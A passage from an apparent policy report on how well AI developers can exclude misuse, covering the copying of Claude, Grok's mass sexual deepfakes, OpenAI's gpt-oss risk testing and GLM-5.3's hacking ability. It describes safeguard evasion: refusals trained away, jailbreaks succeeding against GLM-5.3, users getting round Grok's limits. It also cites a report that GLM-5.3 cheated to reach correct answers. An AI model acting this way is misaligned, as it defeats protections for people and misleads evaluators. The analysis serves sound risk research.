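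Copying a model is more expensive than most misuse because it takes thousands of accounts, a partly trained model to improve, and the chips to train it. Hardly any fraudster could do it alone. But if the copier sells the new model with weak safeguards or publishes its weights, other people get its abilities without doing that work. An attacker's *E* is the lowest exclusion cost among equally able models, so one well-funded copier can lower *E* for every attacker.

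How much copying has contributed to Chinese models is uncertain. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress (quoted in Just Security). Anthropic says its own tests produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but American developers have a commercial interest in attributing rivals' success to theft. The Chinese companies also do their own research, and nobody outside them knows how well their models would have done without Claude's answers.

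Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills is the clearest case of safeguards changing what a copier did. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, the company tried to collect Fable's answers to security problems, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used the other laboratory's model as the main source and Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers. This is a single case, and the account favors Anthropic, which reported it, but it shows a determined copier choosing between closed models by how easy they seemed to exploit.

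Anthropic tried to keep hackers, fraudsters, people in unsupported countries and rival developers from using its public models in these ways. They could get access easily and cheaply by hiding their location, stealing a key or buying from a reseller at a steep discount. The harmful use itself could take much more effort and money. The 2025 espionage group had to build its own system and invent a cover story, and Alibaba needed thousands of accounts and had to replace them when Anthropic banned them. Nobody has published what either of them spent, but the bans and rate limits didn't make it too expensive for Alibaba to carry on for months. Zhipu found this harder with Fable and switched to a model where it was easier.

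## Sexual deepfakes: Grok's hosted service and downloadable image models

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X openly asked Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The spies and rival developers that Anthropic banned, by contrast, had tried to disguise what they were doing. The pictures were deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people made with AI. People also make sexual deepfakes with image models they have downloaded, so both hosted services and published weights can lead to this harm.

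### What Grok allowed

Shortly before 29 December, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images on the site with one click. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes how users then flooded Grok's account with requests to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. The users didn't need the model's weights, any technical skill or, at first, a paid subscription.

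Musk initially joined in. Masnick and Bode recount in *Grok stories* that he had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result. As the media increasingly reported that people were making such images of children, he said anyone who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences".

### Counting the images

The best-documented estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), is that Grok's image feature produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. The centre, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images the feature produced in that period. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. With some AI assistance, the researchers also identified 101 sexualised images in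 the sample of people who were clearly under 18, which scales up to about 23,000.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, but the estimate for children is based on only 101 images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could easily be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The definition matters more, because the centre counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as more explicit images. It did not check the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the people pictured had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised. The number of non-consensual deepfakes is therefore probably well below 3 million. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the centre's definition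 is broader than most legal ones.

Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. The New York Times found that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. In a separate set of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these two percentages gives about 43%, close to the Times's 41%. Over 24 hours, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

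### Restrictions in January and leaks afterwards

xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. This kept out people who would not pay, and a payment card makes a user easier to trace, but subscribers could still ask for the same pictures. On 14 January, 16 days after the surge began, the company added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people. The first step excluded people and the second excluded a use.

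The second step had gaps from the start. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing real people in images after the change on X. According to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were also still on X on 15 January.

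*X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that users could still make fake nudes with Grok in June. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described explicit images still on xAI's platform. Three months later, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). These findings show that people could get around the restrictions, but without counts like January's, it remains unclear how far the restrictions reduced the total.

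### Regulators, arrests and lawsuits

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Three days later it called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left X as its target (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It then tested X and Grok with its own accounts. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

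The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

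Police could act against individual users because the service was hosted. Masnick and Bode report arrests of people accused of using Grok to make child abuse imagery, some after X had reported them to the American clearinghouse for such cases. xAI has also sued a user.

xAI is also a defendant. Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026) describes a class action that the law firm brought in March for three victims, alleging that xAI refused to adopt prevention measures that every other major AI company used. In September, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Robins-Early's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (2026) reports that Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok.

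### Deepfake models for download

By July the class action covered both hosted and downloadable models. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had added Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Lieff Cabraser alleges that the company trained its open-weight models on child abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other people then built "nudify" apps on them. Customers of these apps may need no more skill than Grok users did. If the allegation about the apps is right, published weights can lower *E*, the exclusion cost, even for people who would never install a model themselves.

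The main count of downloadable deepfake tools comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analyses the public descriptions and statistics of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai. Each variant is a version of an image model that somebody has adapted to depict a particular person. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports nearly 35,000 deepfake variants on one popular platform and almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. Most of the variants targeted women.

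That is an average of more than 400 downloads per variant. Downloads are a poor measure of how many images people made, because one person may never use the file while another makes thousands of images with it. Comparing the 15 million downloads with Grok's 3 million images therefore can't show which kind of release did more harm.

The websites that distribute models have some power to exclude. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people. The Oxford Internet Institute added to its account of the study that the removal would cover all 35,000 variants. Anyone looking for a model of a particular actress would have to find another source, but people who had already downloaded one could keep using it.

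Downloadable tools had been available for about three years when Grok's users began making sexualised pictures by the million. Many of those users had presumably never installed an image model. For people acting on impulse, one click on a site they already used took much less effort than even a free download.

### The tools behind child abuse imagery

The evidence on committed child abusers is different. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) draws on the work of analysts who have legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material and help get it removed. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The foundation's announcement, *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), puts the increase over 2024 at 14%. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of the 2025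 videos were in the most severe legal category.

If the 8,029 items include the videos, the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third. Offenders may not have made fewer of them, because the foundation counts only what it finds and assesses, and much of the material is on private devices or in encrypted exchanges that it can't see. The number of reports containing such imagery rose from 193 to 491, much faster than the number of items, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

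The foundation's 8,029 items can't be compared directly with the estimate of 23,000 images from Grok either. The foundation's analysts judged each item against the law, whereas the Grok figure was projected from 101 sampled images under a wider definition.

The foundation describes open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice" because they run privately and nobody moderates what users ask for. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum, some of them made to depict known victims of abuse. They also saw offenders warn one another against hosted services such as Grok's image generator. Some forums ban members who try to use such services, because a provider may keep records that identify them. These offenders accept less capable tools, which the foundation estimates are several months behind commercial services, to reduce their risk of getting caught.

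In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) also describe the arrival of open-source image models in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" that allowed more people to misuse the technology.

### Where closed models are safer

Stella Biderman works at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, but in June 2026 she argued that child abuse imagery is the one clear case in which closed models are safer.

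The forum evidence supports her. Offenders who fear prison avoid hosted services, and the arrests of Grok users suggest their fear is reasonable. A provider can also refuse requests and report the people who make them, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

But Grok was closed too, and researchers estimate that it produced thousands of sexualised images of children in 11 days. It attracted a different group of people. The foundation's evidence about tools comes largely from forums where offenders take care to hide, while Grok's users posted their requests in public, and some may have thought of a bikini picture as a prank. The risk of getting caught strongly deters people who know they are committing a serious crime, but it hardly deters people who don't think they are doing anything wrong, so the convenience of a hosted service matters more to them.

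Biderman's claim therefore holds for closed models whose providers try to prevent this use, but it is too generous to closed models in general. "One clear case" may also be too narrow. With sexual deepfakes of adults, too, a service can refuse requests and trace its users in a way that a downloaded file cannot, and most of the Oxford variants targeted women. The evidence for adults is less clear, though, because no comparable study has examined which tools the makers of those pictures prefer.

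### Being able to exclude and choosing to

Grok was a hosted service, so by type of release it was more excludable than any downloadable model. Yet in the first days of January, *E* for a sexual deepfake was probably lower on Grok, since a downloaded model at least has to be installed. A provider's power to exclude people doesn't raise *E* when the provider doesn't use it.

Unlike the governments that took over village forests, xAI had the means to exclude people as well as the right. The first restrictions apparently took modest effort, since the company limited the feature within two weeks of the surge and tightened it five days later. The leaks in June and September suggest that stopping the most persistent users is harder and takes continuing work.

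X's incentives probably explain part of the delay, because it gained attention from a popular feature while the people in the pictures suffered the harm. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value, and cites reports that its safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Vergnolle also cites a report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

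A publisher of weights has no such unused power after release, since it cannot recall the copies. Before release, it can remove harmful material from the training data. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that this can make a model about ten times more resistant to tampering, but that fairly brief further training still defeats the protection. Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes a method, developed by MIT researchers, for detecting whether a model has been adapted to make illegal images without generating any during the check. Websites that distribute models could use it to find and remove such models after release, which would mainly hinder people who did not yet have a copy.

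Until 9 January 2026, xAI stopped hardly anyone with an X account from making sexual deepfakes, and an account was free and quick to open. From 14 January it tried to block everyone from making them, but people were still getting round the restrictions months later, and nobody has measured how hard this was. The publishers of downloadable image models could not stop anyone who had a copy from misusing it. Misuse still required some equipment and skill and carried a risk of prosecution, though the offenders on the forums chose these models because they thought that risk was lower.

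## Published weights tested before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop people from misusing their copies, so it has to judge the danger beforehand. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. Its researchers had first measured the marginal risk of the release by trying to make the larger model as dangerous as they could and comparing the result with models that people could already use.

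### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and Bommasani set out six steps for assessing marginal risk in February 2024. One of their worked examples is sexual deepfakes.

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here they are mostly individuals or online groups who alter pictures of celebrities or people they know.
2. Establish the risk without open models. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop.
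3. Establish the existing defences. Social media sites can take the pictures down, and a non-profit coordinates removals across several of them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They do in this case, because somebody can adapt one to depict a particular person, and others can then use it with little skill.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading, but websites can remove the versions adapted to depict real people.
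6. State the assumptions. Even if later models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and Bommasani concluded that open models added considerable risk of sexual deepfakes. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown flaws, so their judgment about software flaws needs reassessing.

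Kapoor and Bommasani also checked seven earlier studies, one each on phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery. Six were incomplete, and four of those gave no evidence of marginal risk. For instance, researchers could show that an open model gives accurate facts about dangerous viruses without checking whether the same facts were already on the internet. Kapoor and Bommasani considered these studies insufficient to show that open models make things worse, but did not call them wrong.

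They recognised many grades of access but adopted a "reductive, but useful" division between open and closed models, because many of the risks people attribute to open models arise when the developer gives up control of the weights. They also warned against assuming that closed releases are safer, and wanted assessors to examine how well an API's safeguards work.

### How OpenAI tested the model

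*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss further in two ways. First, they rewarded it for answering unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. Second, they tried to improve its skill in biology or hacking. For biology, they used specialist questions and taught the model to make better use of a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

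OpenAI compared the gpt-oss results with those of o3, then one of its strongest closed models, and, in biology, with those of three recent open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and lower on everything else. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version of the model, puts o3 ahead on those questions too. On a test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, no model reached 36.4%, the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile. In four further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model matched o3 on average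 and beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points.

The hacking results were weaker. On professional-level puzzles the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network unaided. The extra training barely helped, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the puzzles. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a company's live systems would probably attract attention.

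OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below the level it calls "High", which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model already came close to the altered gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

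### Who set the threshold

OpenAI ran the test itself on a model it wanted to release, but it asked three outside reviewers to examine its method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Seventeen of the 22 came from METR, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had met five of METR's six most urgent requests and only partly met the sixth.

The sixth recommendation was for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

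Anyone with enough money and skill can check OpenAI's scores by downloading gpt-oss and repeating the fine-tuning, but the secrecy keeps outsiders from checking why OpenAI considers a model at o3's level safe enough to publish. The choice of o3 also left a fairly small margin between an acceptable model and an unacceptable one, because OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology a few weeks earlier.

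OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models. This worked against its own case, because the comparison probably understates what attackers could already get from those rivals and overstates what gpt-oss added.

### How long the result lasts

Better fine-tuning could make gpt-oss more dangerous than it was in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that adding back the biology texts OpenAI had left out might help an attacker more than their method did. METR noted that the test did not cover an attacker with more resources, or a biology company that retrained the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then published its version. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss if someone does make it more dangerous.

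The open models available for comparison also changed during the test. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as the main open rival to gpt-oss, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 when they came out partway through. According to the model card, those two were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly raised the level of open models in biology. Because this conclusion depended on two models released the same summer, it would soon be out of date.

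Open models soon moved well past that level. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, and that Kimi K2.5 set records for searching and browsing the web in January 2026. GLM-5.3 has since come close to matching Mythos Preview at hacking.

Closed models have also advanced, so being weaker than the best closed model is much less reassuring now than it was in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.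 In 2025 o3 had been well below "High".

### Memory and chips

Licence terms do little to stop people from using published weights, but a lack of hardware can. The memory a model needs, in gigabytes (GB), is roughly

*M* = *N* × *b* / 8,

where *N* is the number of weights in billions and *b* is the number of bits used to store each one. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per weight. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights and needs about 62 GB by this formula, a little less than the actual file, because OpenAI stored some parts more precisely. It fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion weights, can run on a computer with 16 GB, which many home computers have.

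DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights at 8 bits each, so it needs about 671 GB of memory, or at least nine 80 GB chips, compared with one for gpt-oss-120b. At the early 2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, the chips would cost about $225,000 for R1 and $25,000 for gpt-oss-120b, before servers and electricity. Storing R1's weights at lower precision would narrow the gap.

OpenAI's comparison left this difference out. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, though they noted that ease of use could also matter. A model that matches other models in ability can still lower *E*, the exclusion cost, if it runs on a ninth of the hardware. The effect is largest for people who want to run a model privately and have little money.

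### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This excludes a use rather than a person, and it keeps working after publication without anyone enforcing it. It also means the model can't provide that knowledge to honest researchers.

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. The halving seems to have had little effect. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini was trained without this reduction, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once the researchers had trained both to stop refusing.

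Stricter filtering worked better in research by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some without texts related to biological threats. Their filter searched for suspicious terms, and one version sent some flagged documents to a second program that judged their content. The strictest version removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

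These models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and the tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with that tool could read the information without the model, so the model might add little. No defence they tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

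In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and for their largest models it slowed learning of the removed subject as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. This trend is encouraging for frontier models, but those are far larger than any model they tested, and medicine may be easier to separate from other subjects than some dangerous skills are.

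Hacking is probably one of the harder abilities to prevent by filtering training data. Most of gpt-oss's failures on the security puzzles were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. A developer that fixes these weaknesses to improve ordinary programming will also make the model better at hacking, and excluding certain texts from training would not prevent that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

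### Marginal risk and the easiest alternative

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the same as the benefit of withholding it. Both depend on how easily people can get an equally capable alternative, which is also the basis of the substitute prediction.

In the earlier invented example of fraud, every $1,000 of cost deters ten people. Suppose that the easiest existing model has an *E* of $9,000, mostly for hardware, and that 710 people would attempt the fraud with it. Publishing a new open model that does the job equally well for $1,000 would raise the number to 790, an increase of 80 attempts. Withholding it would prevent those 80 until somebody else published a model that was just as cheap to use. If the existing model already had an *E* of $1,000, publishing the new one would add no attempts.

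For this calculation, the three open models are a better comparison than o3 because attackers could already download them, while the version of o3 without refusals existed only inside OpenAI. If o3's public safeguards worked well, a somewhat weaker model with no effective safeguards could still add a lot of risk. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss fell short of o3 is therefore weak evidence about marginal risk by itself, and the finding that other open models were nearly as good as gpt-oss is stronger evidence.

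Judging releases by marginal risk also has a weakness when many developers do it. OpenAI could point to Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and the next developer could point to gpt-oss. If each of ten releases raised the number of attacks by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the ten releases together would raise the number by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and recommends first setting a tolerable level of total risk. Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

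OpenAI let anyone download gpt-oss but tried to prevent its use for serious harm in biology by training the models to refuse such requests and leaving some material out of the training data. Its own researchers removed the refusals without making the model less capable, and anyone who found a version altered this way would need only a suitable computer to run it. Making the larger model better at dangerous biology took specialist skill and, in the scenario OpenAI assumed, a budget of more than a million dollars. The resulting model was still generally no better than o3.

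## Published weights with advanced hacking ability: GLM-5.3

The hacking results for gpt-oss were reassuring mainly because the model wasn't very good at hacking. A year later, in August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of a far more capable model, GLM-5.3, for free download. This programming model can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. Anthropic had introduced a similar ability in April but let only approved organisations use it.

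In August 2026, much the same hacking ability spread from a few dozen organisations to anyone with suitable hardware. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on excludability, because researchers can study the change almost as if they had arranged it. The comparison is imperfect, since closed models and defences were improving over the same months, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Z.ai had not published the weights.

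### Two weeks of restricted access

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

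The two weeks ended on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview arrived less than three months after Anthropic forecast, in June, that this would take 6 to 12 months. Z.ai also released a smaller and cheaper version, GLM-5.3-Flash, in the last week of August.

Two weeks is a short head start for defenders. In a set of Firefox security fixes that Anthropic had studied, the median wait before a fix reached a release was 19 days, which Anthropic called fast by industry standards. At that pace, if a partner had found a flaw on 14 August and fixed it the same day, the fix would still have reached most users too late. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can send out urgent fixes sooner, but many other software makers take weeks or months.

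Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over the previous model, GLM-5.2, to further training of the same base model. It describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. The extent of the ability may have been unexpected, but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks. Anthropic also says Zhipu's employees collected American models' answers to security problems before the release. GLM-5.2 had been available for download since June, so another developer with enough money and skill could have tried similar training even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3.

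### Whom a licence can exclude

Z.ai said it had added three kinds of protection to GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a blog post of 4 September, reports that an outside group had already posted a copy of Flash with the refusals removed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had warned in July that people running GLM-5.2 themselves could get round its safeguards.

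A licence is the other way a publisher can still exclude people. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released a model with 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which excludes nobody because it lets anyone use, alter and sell what it covers. The model card lists the full GLM-5.3 at 753 billion weights, so the report is probably about Flash.

A stricter licence could require large hosting companies to pass a security review before they offer a model to customers. A developer has some chance of enforcing this rule because such companies have known addresses, contracts and lawyers. The rule would matter because few people can run the full GLM-5.3 themselves. At 8 bits per weight, it needs about 753 GB of memory, or at least ten 80 GB chips, which would cost about $250,000 at the early 2025 price. Someone without that money has to rent the chips or use a host. If the reviewed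 hosts watched for abuse, *E*, the exclusion cost, would rise for people who depend on them.

The same clause would do nothing about a criminal hacker who keeps a private copy. Volunteers have posted 37 compressed versions of the full model. One that stored each weight in 4 bits would need about 377 GB of memory, or five chips. Flash runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to jyn.dev, which an ordinary person with savings could afford. A criminal can also use other people's machines. Z.ai could not get the files back either. Its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in one month, though some were probably repeat downloads by the same people and automated systems. jyn.dev argues that even a government ban on hosting the weights would achieve little, because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites.

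### How good the model is at hacking

A month earlier, open-weight models had looked much weaker. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due to be released. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the programs in web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The best models achieved it on an average of 20.

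The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-guarded one. The American models had their safeguards switched off, so their scores don't show what the public could get from them. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

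Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws and published its results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers the results.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the top level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice in seven of its eight top-level results. The institute confirmed this by executing the model's submissions, so the score doesn't depend on a plausible description of an attack. All 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 each.

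In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, well below GLM-5.2, because it never submitted any work for scoring on 32 tasks. The score rose more than thirteenfold after the institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. A low first score is therefore poor evidence that an open-weight model is safe, since attackers can keep adjusting the setup for as long as they like.

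The high score may also overstate the model's hacking ability. The test ran V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser. All 41 flaws were public, so the model may have seen explanations of them during training.

CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. CAISI measured a higher score on the 41 flaws than the Japanese institute did, about 9.8 out of 16, but it took the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the institute made one. Z.ai's own figure is about 8.7.

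In a direct comparison by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, also reports that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

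Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers think open ones are dangerous, but two government institutes with nothing to sell reached broadly similar conclusions about the model's ability. The finding about safeguards is also consistent with other tests. It probably matters little to a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals from a private copy, but it matters more to people who use the model unmodified.

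Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model completed 3 of them at least once and refused none. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best closed model, completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

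In a different test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, sometimes by giving it an early clue and sometimes only by confirming what it had already found. Such memory helps less with a company's private software, so the test may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do there. It would still help an attacker targeting widely used open-source programs.

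### The gap between a fix and an update

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried something closer to what a criminal might do. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before all Firefox users have received the update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can learn about the flaw from the fix while users are still exposed.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe using GLM-5.3 to attack six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. They gave it up to 48 hours and only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by visiting a prepared web page. The fastest success took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing.

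The $1,000 excludes most of what Epoch spent on Firefox, which was more than $100,000 including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal wouldn't need to repeat all of that research, but would need some of the skill behind it. Ament and colleagues spent roughly another $100,000 on similar, unsuccessful attacks on Chrome. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which should make the next attempt harder.

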